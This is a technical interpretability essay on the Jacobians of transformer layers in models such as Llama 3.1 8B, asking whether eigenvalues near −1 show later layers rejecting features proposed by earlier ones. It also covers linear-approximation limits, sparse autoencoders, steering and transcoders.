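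For an ideal image denoiser, by contrast, the Jacobian is symmetric. Suppose each pixel of an image has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The ideal denoiser returns the average of all possible clean images, weighted by their probability given the noisy one. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* reproduces the classical proof that the denoiser's output minus its input is σ² times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The 2024 paper shows that this difference corresponds to a layer's contribution. Its Jacobian is a matrix of second derivatives, so it is symmetric.

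Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use a related identity, which for this kind of noise reads

I + J = C/σ²,

where C is the covariance of the possible clean images given the noisy one. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so no eigenvalue of J can be below −1. Here −1 really does mean erased. It marks a direction in which the noisy image leaves no uncertainty about the clean one, so the denoiser treats any small change in that direction as noise and removes it. An eigenvalue of 0 means that the remaining variance equals the variance of the noise. Positive eigenvalues occur where the remaining variance is greater, for instance when the noisy image lies halfway between two very different clean images.

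The guarantee depends on the noise as well as the denoiser. If the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, the ideal Jacobian is symmetric only after rescaling the axes to make the noise equally strong in every direction, according to *Energy-Tweedie* (2025). For denoisers that only approximate the ideal, *Regularization by Denoising* (2018) concludes that it is difficult to say anything about symmetry in general.

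Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, tested this on a denoiser trained on ImageNet photographs. Its Jacobians were markedly asymmetric, and their lowest eigenvalues were negative, which is impossible for the ideal block Jacobian. They also trained a small model on artificial data for which they could calculate the ideal Jacobian and compare it directly with the learned one. A network can thus end up with an asymmetric Jacobian even when the ideal solution to its task has a symmetric one. Training a language model to predict tokens gives no comparable reason for a layer's Jacobian to be symmetric.

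### Editing the perpendicular part of an update

An experiment on running models suggests that perpendicular changes matter a great deal to what a transformer computes. He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each sublayer's update into a part parallel to the incoming residual vector and a part perpendicular to it. They then scaled one part up or down in every layer without changing the weights.

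In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by tens of thousands for attention and by millions for the MLPs. Edits to the parallel part did far less damage, though they did more in the MLPs than in attention. Performance collapsed quickly when He and colleagues scaled the parallel part of the MLP updates outside the range from 0 to 1.

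The mildest edit was inside attention. It removed the part of the information a token collects from other tokens that is parallel to the token's own value vector (the vector it contributes to attention). This lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 60.1%. The parallel part mattered more on a set of tasks with long inputs, where removing it reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B from 86.9% to 75.6% at about 4,000 tokens and from 79.3% to 62.0% at about 12,000.

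Some of this asymmetry is expected, because the parallel part occupies one dimension out of thousands and later sublayers normalize away the overall length of the stream. Scaling both parts by the same factor also doesn't change them by equal amounts. However, He and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in a separate comparison of compressed models. They measured the errors that four compression settings introduced into the attention updates of Qwen3-4B. Ranking the settings by error perpendicular to the original update matched their order of quality, but ranking them by parallel error did not.

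These experiments split updates, not Jacobians, relative to the current state or, for compression, relative to the original update. The off-axis response compares a perturbation with the change it causes, and this change can be unrelated to the update's direction relative to the state. For example, a single sublayer with normalized input may write a large update parallel to x, but its response to a small perturbation along x is zero. The results therefore give a reason to measure off-axis responses but do not show how large they are.

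### Reporting the off-axis response beside each eigenvalue

Measuring them would cost little. Since λv and Av are perpendicular,

‖Av‖² = ‖Jv‖² − λ².

Computing S already requires J, so the only extra step is to multiply J by the selected eigenvectors. For the fifty that Patrawala and colleagues select in each case, this takes a fraction of the time needed to compute J. Plotting the length of Av against λ would distinguish directions that the layer erases from those it moves elsewhere, and untouched directions from those that produce a response at right angles.

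Graikos and colleagues acknowledge that trained denoisers' Jacobians are not perfectly symmetric, but they treat the eigenvalues as real and positive and calculate each one as the length of Jv, where J is the denoiser's full Jacobian. When J is asymmetric, that length combines the response along v with the response at right angles to it, so eigenvalues reported this way need careful interpretation.

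Where many eigenvalues lie close together, as they do near −1 in the TLCM histogram, small changes in J can mix their eigenvectors, so the length of Av for any single eigenvector v means little. The root-mean-square length over the whole group is more stable because it doesn't depend on which perpendicular vectors the software chooses to span the group. The baseline for its square is the average of ‖Av‖² over all 4,096 eigenvectors, which equals the sum of the squared entries of A divided by 4,096.

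The measurement matters as much for the cases without TLCM. Patrawala and colleagues infer from the peak at zero that those layers do not interact significantly with the previous layer's contribution. This inference would hold if the off-axis responses at the peak were well below the baseline. If the responses were close to the baseline, the layers would be responding to the previous contribution by writing in other directions.

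## How far a local linear description of one layer reaches

The eigenvalues of S and the off-axis response both come from J, a derivative at a single point, so they describe how a layer responds to a tiny change in one input vector. The claim that a layer erases what the previous layer wrote is about much larger changes, up to the previous layer's entire contribution.

### Testing the linear approximation

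Patrawala and colleagues tested the approximation by adding a multiple of the previous layer's contribution, Δ = αa, and comparing the layer's actual response with JΔ. They defined the error as

err(Δ) = ‖f(x + Δ) − f(x) − JΔ‖ / ‖f(x + Δ) − f(x)‖.

An error of 0 means the linear description is exact, and an error of 1 means the mismatch is as long as the response. They used 46 randomly selected Jacobians from TLCM cases and values of α from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. For |α| below 0.1 they report a consistent error of around 5%, which they consider small enough for the eigenvalue analysis. The only grid value with |α| below 0.1 is zero, where the formula gives 0/0, so the 5% presumably refers to α = ±0.1.

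A 5% error is usually too small to change whether the layer appears to correct a perturbation. Let c be the cosine similarity between Δ and the actual response. The mismatch can shift the response's component along Δ by at most err times the response's length, so JΔ gives the right sign for that component whenever err is smaller than |c|. At a cosine of −0.2, a 5% error cannot flip the sign, but the estimated strength of the correction could still be off by a quarter.

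The relative error should grow roughly in proportion to α, because the response grows with α and the largest neglected term grows with α². An error of 5% at α = 0.1 therefore extrapolates to about 25% at α = 0.5, which is too large to be safe at a cosine of −0.2. Removing the contribution entirely means setting α = −1, twice the size of the largest perturbation in the test, where the same extrapolation gives an error of about 50%.

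RMSNorm alone can produce errors of this size. Suppose a perturbation is perpendicular to x and t times as long. The derivative treats the normalized vector as moving in a straight line, but normalization keeps its length fixed, so it moves along an arc. The linear prediction of the change in the normalized vector is off by 5% at t = 0.1, 26% at t = 0.5 and 54% at t = 1. This error depends on the perturbation's length relative to the residual stream rather than to a. If the previous layer added little compared with what was already in the stream, the approximation could hold even for removing all of a.

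Some evidence suggests that the local linear description holds fairly well along a. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous contribution, the amount the next layer wrote along it changed from about −0.135 to +0.14 times that contribution, an average slope of about −0.275 between α = −1 and α = 0. The local slopes they measured from Jacobians were −0.339 with TLCM and −0.125 without it. The sizes are similar, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples and the first also removed some shared components. The nearly straight lines in the scaling experiment also suggest the response along a is close to linear. Neither result tests the part of the response at right angles to a, which is most of the response when the cosine is near −0.2.

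### Realistic sizes for single eigenvectors

Interpreting a single eigenvalue requires a much smaller perturbation than removing all of a. The fifty eigenvectors that Patrawala and colleagues selected in each case account for about 15% of the squared length of a, or 0.3% each on average. Removing one of these components therefore changes the input by about 5.5% of the length of a, and removing all fifty changes it by about 39%.

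The size of a single component falls within the range where the error was about 5%. But the test only moved the input along a, and a layer can be more nonlinear in some directions than in others. For example, a perturbation that changes the gates of many MLP neurons will give a larger error than one of the same length that barely changes them.

A direct test would need only one extra run of the layer for each eigenvector. Let q = v · a be the component of a along a unit eigenvector v. Removing this component from the input gives a finite-size counterpart to the eigenvalue:

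λ_finite = v · (f(x) − f(x − qv)) / q.

If λ_finite is close to λ, the eigenvalue describes what the layer does to the amount of v that the previous layer actually wrote. The perpendicular part of the same difference, divided by q, is the off-axis response at that size. Removing all fifty components together would show whether their separate effects add up, as the linear description predicts.

For the whole contribution, calculus offers an exact alternative:

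f(x) − f(x − a) = J̃a,

where J̃ is the average of the Jacobians at all points on the line from x − a to x. The symmetric part of J̃ therefore gives the exact sign of the layer's response to a being present rather than absent. Ten points along the line would give a reasonable estimate at ten times the cost of a single Jacobian. For vectors other than a, J̃ gives only an average of local responses.

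### Strong amplification

At the other extreme, Patrawala and colleagues amplified the previous contribution far beyond its normal size. Apart from some outliers, the correction began to weaken above α = 2, where the contribution is three times its normal size. (In their discussion, they instead give the threshold as twice the normal size, which would be α = 1.) They suggest that the correction mechanism saturates.

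Their plots show cosine similarity, however, which can weaken even if the layer is perfectly linear. Suppose a = (1, 0), the next layer normally writes b(0) = (−0.2, 1), and Ja = (−0.3, −0.5). A linear layer then writes b(α) = b(0) + αJa:

| α | Contribution b(α) | Component along a | Cosine similarity with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.2 | −0.20 |
| 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.71 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 | −1.00 |
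| 4 | (−1.4, −1) | −1.4 | −0.81 |
| 10 | (−3.2, −4) | −3.2 | −0.62 |

The cosine reverses direction after α = 2 because the part of b(α) perpendicular to a starts growing again. The component along a keeps falling linearly, so plotting that component would distinguish saturation from this geometric effect.

A layer's contribution must eventually saturate in any model that normalizes the input to each sublayer, as Llama 3.1 8B does. As α grows, a dominates the residual stream, and the normalized input approaches a fixed vector that depends only on the direction of a. The layer's contribution then approaches a fixed vector too, while αJa grows without limit unless Ja is zero. The linear description must fail at some α with this architecture, but the published curves don't establish where.

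### Effects on other tokens

J describes how a change at one token affects the layer's contribution at the same token. Attention also carries the change to later tokens. Aubry and colleagues computed a separate Jacobian for each pair of tokens. We can write it as J_st, the derivative of the contribution at token t with respect to the input at token s. It is zero when s comes after t, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For a text of 1,000 tokens, 500,500 of these matrices can be nonzero in each layer, and only 1,000 of them are same-token Jacobians.

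When the input changes at several positions, the contribution at token t changes by

J_1tΔ₁ + J_2tΔ₂ + … + J_ttΔ_t.

The previous layer writes at every position, so removing its contribution from the whole text involves the derivatives between tokens as well as the same-token ones. Suppose there are two tokens, each with a single number as its residual stream. Both same-token derivatives are −0.3, and the derivative of the layer's contribution at the second token with respect to the first token's input is 1. The joint Jacobian has rows (−0.3, 0) and (1, −0.3). If we increase only the second token's input by 1, the layer cancels 30% of the increase. If we increase both inputs by 1, the layer's contribution at the second token rises by 0.7, so the layer reinforces the same increase that it partly cancels when only the second token's input changes.

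The symmetric part of this joint Jacobian has eigenvalues −0.8 and 0.2, and the positive one shows that the layer can reinforce some joint changes. The eigenvalues of the joint Jacobian itself are both −0.3, whatever effect the first token has on the second. For a text of any length, the joint Jacobian is block-triangular because attention runs only forward. Its eigenvalues are therefore those of its diagonal blocks, the same-token Jacobians, and do not reflect how the layer moves information between tokens.

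Cross-token effects may matter less for the correction in Llama 3.1 8B than this example suggests. Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced most of the same-token correction to the MLP, which works on each position separately. Changes at earlier tokens can reach the MLP only through attention, so they can add to or offset its correction, but they don't remove the path that produces it.

A joint Jacobian for 1,000 tokens of this model would have about 4.1 million rows, far too many for a full eigendecomposition, but measuring the response to one joint change takes a single Jacobian-vector product. Researchers who want separate matrices could start with nearby tokens, because *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the effects measured by the Jacobian lens are concentrated at positions soon after the perturbed token. But the lens covers everything from one layer to the end of the network,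 so a single layer could behave differently.

### A layer with no context to read

The last-token vectors that Fernando and Guitchounts pass through an isolated layer come from a normal run, so earlier layers have already mixed context into them, but the layer itself has none to read. The derivative of attention shows what this changes. Leaving out normalization, one attention head writes

w₁Mx₁ + w₂Mx₂ + … + w_tMx_t,

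where w_s is the attention weight on token s and M is the matrix that turns a token's vector into what the head writes. A change in x_t affects this sum in two ways. It changes the last vector, which gives the term w_tM in the derivative, and it changes the weights, which determine how much the token collects from each position.

When a token is processed in isolation, w_t is always 1 and the second effect disappears. If its attention weight on itself is normally 0.05, isolating it makes the first term 20 times too large. The attention output is also part of the MLP's input, so the MLP's gates and Jacobian change too. The direction of the overall error is hard to predict.

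Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that using only last tokens from WikiText could affect their results, but they expect the findings to hold for other inputs. Using more varied texts would not restore the missing context.

### Averaging over tokens

Because every token has its own Jacobian, a general statement about a layer has to combine many of them. One option is to average the matrices and then compute eigenvalues. Another is to compute eigenvalues for each token and pool them, as in the TLCM histogram. Suppose a layer has these Jacobians at two tokens:

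J₁ = diag(−1, 0.5) and J₂ = diag(0.5, −1).

At each of the two tokens, the layer erases one direction and strengthens the other by half, and the directions swap roles between tokens. Pooling the eigenvalues gives −1, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, which preserves the two peaks. Averaging the matrices gives diag(−0.25, −0.25), which describes a layer that weakens every direction equally, by a quarter.

Averaging the symmetric parts of the Jacobians across tokens cannot widen the range of eigenvalues. The lowest eigenvalue of the average is at least the average of the lowest eigenvalues, and the highest is at most the average of the highest. If the eigenvectors at 1,000 tokens were unrelated, the eigenvalues of the average would spread only about 1/32 as widely as those of a single token.

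The average of unsymmetrized Jacobians can have expanding or contracting directions that the individual matrices' eigenvalues don't show. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) has only zero eigenvalues, and so does its transpose, but their average has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Averaging also changes singular values. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* compares the 100 largest singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their average in four open language models, and finds that they differ. Those Jacobians run from the middle of the network to the final layer, so the difference may be larger or smaller for a single layer.

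The pooled eigenvalues would be the same if J₂ equaled J₁, so they can't show whether the layer corrects the same directions at every token.

### Whether the corrected subspace is stable

No one appears to have measured how much a layer's corrected subspace changes from token to token. The closest evidence comes from Aubry and colleagues, who compared the leading singular vectors of same-token Jacobians at different tokens. They found strong alignment in trained models but none in untrained ones. For Jacobians between different tokens, the alignment varied from pair to pair.

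This makes a stable corrected subspace more plausible but does not prove that one exists. The leading singular vectors are the directions in which the layer responds most strongly, which need not be the directions it corrects most. The plots also show absolute values, which hide the sign of the response. The Jacobians at two tokens could therefore look perfectly aligned even if the layer erased a direction at one token and doubled it at the other.

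A direct measurement could use the overlap ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖²/k, with the Frobenius norm, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k most strongly corrected eigenvectors of S at each of two tokens. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and about k/4,096 if they are unrelated. The choice of k matters because, with the eigenvectors for all 3,000 or so negative eigenvalues, unrelated subspaces would overlap by about 0.73. Even the lowest possible overlap would be about 0.63, since two subspaces of that size must intersect in 4,096 dimensions. With k = 50, unrelated subspaces would overlap by only about 0.012.

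*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* defines a measure that would cover the whole response, including its off-axis part. Applied to a single layer, this *context coherence* is the length of the average response to v divided by the average length of the response:

‖mean of J_c v‖ / mean of ‖J_c v‖,

where c runs over contexts. It is 1 if the responses all point the same way and 0 if they cancel. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, coherence was much higher than in the ideal solution for a feature whose effect should have reversed at random with context. The paper suggests that transformers may favor processing that doesn't depend on context, which would also make corrected directions more stable, although a two-layer model on an artificial task is weak evidence for this.

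Context coherence is also 1 whether the layer always erases a direction v or always doubles it. To keep the sign, one can take a corrected eigenvector v from one token and compute vᵀJ_c v with the Jacobians of other tokens. If the values stay near −1, the layer cancels that direction regardless of context. If they are about −0.3, the average over random directions in the TLCM cases, the strong correction was specific to the first token.

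## Whether corrected directions hold features the model has rejected

Patrawala and colleagues suggest an explanation for eigenvalues near −1, which they call the *propose-and-reject hypothesis*. In this account, a layer writes several candidate features, which are directions that represent concepts, to the residual stream. The next layer gathers context through attention and removes the candidates that don't fit it.

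Their example is the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202". One layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at this token. The next layer, using the digits before the token, would remove "hundred" and "thousand" and leave "million". The corrected directions would then hold the rejected readings of the number.

The example is hypothetical, and Patrawala and colleagues say they "do not explicitly test" the hypothesis. In their counts, "202" averages about 17 corrections, the most of any token, but most of its occurrences probably come from years rather than large numbers. Llama's tokenizer splits 2024 into "202" and "4". If each of the 100 prompts opened with the same two dates, as the 204 occurrences of "Date" suggest, those dates would account for about 200 of the 265 occurrences of "202".

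Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that layers correct contributions from other tokens as much as they correct the token's own. This could still be consistent with the hypothesis, because candidates from another token should fit the present context even less well, so a layer that removes unsuitable features ought to remove them too. Layers also reinforce the token's own contribution more, which fits the hypothesis because they would be keeping the suitable candidates. The nearly equal correction of random directions is harder to explain, because those directions are unlikely to represent candidates of any kind.

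### From a corrected direction to a rejected feature

Eigenvalues bear only on the geometric claim that a layer responds against certain directions. The semantic claim also requires that these directions stand for concepts, that the previous layer wrote them as candidates, and that the next layer removes them because of the context. The eigenvectors are a poor guide to individual concepts.

Eigenvectors of S are always at right angles to one another, but learned features need not be. Researchers often look for features with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Patrawala and colleagues describe these directions as orthogonal, but a space can't hold more mutually orthogonal directions than it has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained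 SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and that many directions could all be orthogonal only in a space with at least 34 million dimensions. Researchers usually assume that models use directions that are only nearly orthogonal to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is known as the *superposition hypothesis*.

Suppose the features "hundred" and "thousand" lie 60 degrees apart in a plane, along (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). A layer that erases the first and leaves the second unchanged has an update Jacobian J with rows (−1, 0.58) and (0, 0). The eigenvectors of J are exactly the two features, with eigenvalues −1 and 0. The symmetric part of J has eigenvalues of about −1.08 and 0.08, and each of its eigenvectors is 15 degrees away from the nearest feature. This error is smaller when the features are closer to orthogonal. At a cosine similarity of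 0.1, it is about 3 degrees.

When there are more features than dimensions, a layer can't treat each one independently, at least for small changes. If three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, the third is the negative of the sum of the other two. A linear response that erases two of them must also erase the third, even if that feature fits the context.

The other reason is that eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues are not unique. If two eigenvectors both have eigenvalue −1, any two perpendicular directions in their plane are equally valid eigenvectors, and the software's choice is arbitrary. When eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can turn the eigenvectors a long way. For example, if a symmetric 2×2 matrix has eigenvalues −1 and −0.99 along the two axes, adding 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries turns its eigenvectors by 22.5 degrees. This also affects the selection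 of the fifty eigenvectors with the largest shares of the previous contribution, since one choice of axes may put the whole share on a single eigenvector and another may split it evenly between two.

If all other eigenvalues are well separated from these two, a small change in J barely moves the plane, however much the axes turn within it. A corrected subspace can therefore be well defined even when none of its individual axes is meaningful, so it makes more sense to ask which features lie mostly inside the subspace than to label each eigenvector. The subspace must have a gap between its eigenvalues and the rest, because a cutoff among closely spaced eigenvalues would make the subspace arbitrary too.

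### Overshooting, self-repair and attracting basins

A layer can also oppose the previous one without rejecting any concept. In the normalization account, for example, a sublayer that receives no information about the length of the residual vector writes too much, and the next layer removes the excess.

Layers still oppose each other in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, and more strongly in Gemma 2 than in the original Gemma, which suggests that this isn't the full explanation. Patrawala and colleagues also argue that trimming an excess should weaken the whole contribution, while the eigenvalues suggest that the layer corrects some parts and reinforces others.

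The evidence from OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 is convincing against missing length information as the explanation, but less convincing against overshooting in general. Both models normalize each sublayer's output, so its length is nearly the same at every token, apart from the effect of learned weights. A sublayer therefore can't easily write a small vector when it has little to add, and the next layer may still have to remove some of what it wrote.

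Self-repair and erasure overlap as explanations, because ordinary erasure can look like repair. Suppose an early component raises a token's score by x, and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The later component seems to have compensated for the damage, but it has just stopped erasing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this *anti-erasure* and finds it in small sets of MLP neurons.

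Anti-erasure explains about half of the reversal that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured when they removed the previous layer's contribution. If the correction had only stopped, the next layer would have written almost nothing along that contribution, but it wrote about as much in the same direction as it normally writes in the opposite direction. The rest of the reversal must come from active repair or from content that both layers would have written anyway. Erasure measured on token scores has a link to meaning that eigenvalues lack, because it shows which output the later component opposes, but it doesn't show that context made that output unsuitable.

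In a third account, correction is a pull toward familiar states. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated residual vectors at constant length in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and observed what later layers did to them. Changes in the input produced relatively small changes in the output near vectors from real text, and much larger ones about 90 degrees away. The researchers interpret the regions around real vectors as basins that attract nearby states.

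They also generated artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones. At many layers the artificial vectors shrank while real ones grew, and this difference faded as the vectors passed through more layers. At each model's best layer, the amount of growth alone separated real from artificial vectors almost perfectly, with scores of 0.965 to 0.997 out of 1.

Near an attracting state, a layer opposes most small disturbances, whatever they represent. This account therefore fits the broad correction of random directions better than propose-and-reject does. Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to MLPs, and the growth profiles they measured looked similar with the full context and with only a start-of-text marker. A layer that rejects candidates based on context should behave differently when that context is removed.

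Basins explain less about a normal run, in which no experimenter has disturbed anything. They could produce opposing contributions there only if the previous layer pushed the stream away from its usual states, which is a form of overshooting. Basins also don't directly predict the group of eigenvalues near +0.5. More than one of these processes may be at work.

### Neurons that strengthen what they detect

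The weights of individual neurons should help to show where features disappear. Gerstner and Schütze found enrichment neurons in early layers and depletion neurons in late ones. This order fits poorly with the hypothesis that corrected directions hold rejected features, because adjacent layers oppose each other most in the first two-thirds of the network. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025) also places the suppression of irrelevant features in the last of four stages of processing, after earlier layers have built the features up.

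The trace of the Jacobian, the sum of its diagonal entries, shows how far weights alone can settle the question. Divided by 4,096, it is the mean eigenvalue of both J and S, so a negative trace means that the layer corrects more than it reinforces on average. Let n be the normalized vector that an MLP neuron receives. The neuron has linear input weights r, gate weights g and output weights w, and it adds the vector

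φ(g · n)(r · n) w,

where φ is the Swish function. By the product rule, a small change δ in n changes the coefficient of w by

φ(g · n)(r · δ) + φ′(g · n)(r · n)(g · δ).

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives the same first-order formula for a whole MLP. The change is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector k, so the neuron's Jacobian is wkᵀ. The trace of such a matrix is w · k, which gives

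φ(g · n)(w · r) + φ′(g · n)(r · n)(w · g).

Adding this up over all neurons gives the trace of the MLP's Jacobian with respect to its normalized input. Including the normalization changes w to Nw in both dot products, where N is the Jacobian of RMSNorm. The trace of the full layer also has a term for attention and another for changes that reach the MLP through attention.

Gerstner and Schütze measure the similarity of r and w, which gives the sign of w · r. The formula multiplies w · r by φ(g · n), whose sign depends on the input. This matters most for *conditional enrichment* neurons, in which r and w are similar and g is nearly perpendicular to both. Because w · g is close to zero for these neurons, only the formula's first term matters, and it is negative whenever g · n is negative. They make up about 35% of the MLP neurons in OLMo-7B, compared with less than 4% for the corresponding depletion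 neurons.

Suppose a layer has 100 such neurons with w · r = 1. Ten have a gate reading of 1, where Swish is about 0.73, and ninety have a reading of −1, where it is about −0.27. The ten open gates contribute about 7.3 to the trace and the other ninety about −24.2, for a total of −16.9. All 100 are enrichment neurons by their weights, yet the layer corrects on average. If most gates in the early-middle layers are slightly negative, having many enrichment neurons there could even help cause the opposition between layers.

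Sign changes of this kind occur on real text. One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has weights that should remove the word "again" from the stream. Gerstner and Schütze found that when "again" was a plausible next word but only weakly represented, as after "once", the gate was weakly negative and the neuron strengthened the word instead.

The weights also don't predict the pattern in GPT-2. Gerstner and Schütze note that earlier researchers found most of GPT-2's depletion neurons in its early layers, the reverse of the order in gated models. But adjacent layers in GPT-2 don't consistently oppose each other.

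The gates could carry out a version of propose-and-reject in which rejection depends on context. If a neuron's gate detects that a verb should come next and its other weights stand for "review", the neuron strengthens "review" when a verb is likely and weakens it slightly when a verb is somewhat unlikely. But if thousands of unrelated gates happen to be slightly negative at every token, they produce a general contraction instead. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the gates that weaken a feature respond to evidence against it. Gerstner and Schütze plan to remove groups of neurons to test their roles but have not yet reported results.

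### What the hypothesis would explain about interpretability tools

Patrawala and colleagues draw three consequences from their hypothesis, about SAE descriptions, steering and transcoders. Each starts from a real observation, but no direct evidence links any of them to correction between layers.

SAE features often activate on text that doesn't match their descriptions. An SAE that reads the residual stream after one layer can't distinguish lasting features from candidates that the next layer is about to remove, so some of its features might respond to content that soon disappears. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well text matched a feature's description. For four features chosen for their simple meanings, text that activated the feature strongly matched well, and text that activated it weakly matched less well. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique,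 points out that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature counts as irrelevant to the bridge on this scale.

Templeton and colleagues offer several simpler explanations. A weak activation could express low confidence or a related idea, such as another San Francisco landmark, or it could come from overlap between features or flaws in the SAE. They add that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without rebuilding the model's vectors much less accurately, so these activations seem to carry little content.

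Unlike the others, the propose-and-reject account predicts that activations that don't match their text should disappear after the next layer more often than those that do. Existing comparisons of SAEs at different layers don't test this. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features from layers 5 and 6. Descriptions of the most similar pairs had an average similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.157 for the least similar. Some features keep their meaning from one layer to the next, but a direction can appear in both dictionaries even if the second layer often erases it.

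The second consequence concerns *steering*, changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to its residual stream or holding a feature at a chosen level. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need such extreme values to overcome correction.

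This is doubtful for a typical direction. If the next layer cancels about a third of an addition, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured along the previous contribution, making the addition 1.5 times as large restores the original effect. A factor of ten would be needed only if five or six layers in a row each cancelled a third. Under the linear description, no amount would be enough for a direction with eigenvalue −1, so amplification would help only if the correction saturates.

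Steering also doesn't always need a factor of ten. Templeton and colleagues made the model report a nonexistent error in correct code by setting a feature to three times its maximum. In experiments with 29 features from the same model, Anthropic found that steering factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to general capabilities.

A strong push may instead be needed because the stream has to cross the boundary of a basin before later layers carry it to a new state. Finlayson and colleagues chose the strength for each input so that the stream landed in the basin for Chinese. The model then produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than with a fixed strength.

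The third consequence concerns *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a component's output from its input. Patrawala and colleagues argue that transcoders have an advantage because they can represent a correction as a response to something in the input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared the two methods on MLPs in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The table shows how accurately a language model could use a feature's description to identify text that activates the feature, and how much prediction loss rose when each method's output replaced the MLP's. The transcoders in the table are skip transcoders, which add a linear map from input to output.

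| Model | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

If correction caused the advantage, the advantage should be largest in models with strong correction. Gemma 2, which shows pronounced opposition between layers, has the largest reduction in loss, as expected, but the smallest gain in accuracy. Four models are also too few to establish a trend, especially since the models and their dictionaries differ in size.

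The linear map may be more informative than the gap. Transcoders for Pythia 160M without the map increased loss more than SAEs did, so the gain in faithfulness depends on it. A fixed linear map can represent a correction that is the same in every context, but not a choice among candidates. Paulo and colleagues leave analyzing these maps to future work. Computing the eigenvalues of the maps' symmetric parts would show how much of the correction needs no context.

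### Experiments that could decide

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have labeled corrected subspaces, removed them, or compared steering along corrected and neutral directions.

As a first test, a researcher could train linear probes to find the directions u for "thousand" and "million", then compute uᵀJu at the token "202" in "808,202" and "1,808,202". If the hypothesis holds, the layer should correct "thousand" much more in the second number than in the first. This test uses no eigenvectors, so it avoids the problems of orthogonality and mixing. Replacing the attention output in one context with that from the other would then show whether attention causes the change.

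For ordinary text, one could take the SAE features active after a layer and measure how much of each feature lies in the next layer's corrected subspace. Judges who don't know which features came from that subspace would rate whether each feature represents a plausible but wrong reading of the text. Features from a neutral subspace of the same size would serve as the comparison.

Removing the corrected part of a contribution before the next layer receives it is a weak test if that layer would have erased the part completely, because the stream after the layer is the same either way, whatever the part represents. A better test would be to let the next layer make its correction and then add the erased part back. If this part holds rejected candidates, the model should become more likely to treat 1,808,202 as a number in the thousands. Adding a vector of the same length from the corrected subspace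 at an unrelated token should not have this effect.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing steering experiment, and it used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. It ranked directions by the curvature of a behavioral loss, which measures how abruptly the model's output changes as the steering vector changes. The most sensitive directions held only 1% to 5% of the squared length of standard steering vectors, but steering along them alone tended to reverse the intended behavior in all 36 conditions. Removing them improved the generated text in all 25 conditions tested. Because this curvature reflects all the later layers together, the results don't show whether directions that the next layer corrects are harder to steer along.

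A comparison based on S would need to match directions by how much real activations vary along them, as well as by the length of the push, because the same push can be ordinary along one direction and extreme along another. The directions should also have similar off-axis responses, since a corrected direction may still influence the output through what the layer writes at right angles to it. For strong steering, the Jacobian at the starting point no longer applies. *Activation Flow* (2026) handles a similar problem by recomputing its Jacobian at every point along the path.

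Even then, a weaker effect from steering along corrected directions would confirm only the geometric claim, because the next layer by definition cancels the component along a direction with eigenvalue −1. The results would support the semantic claim only if the same feature were easy to steer where it fits the text and hard to steer where it doesn't.
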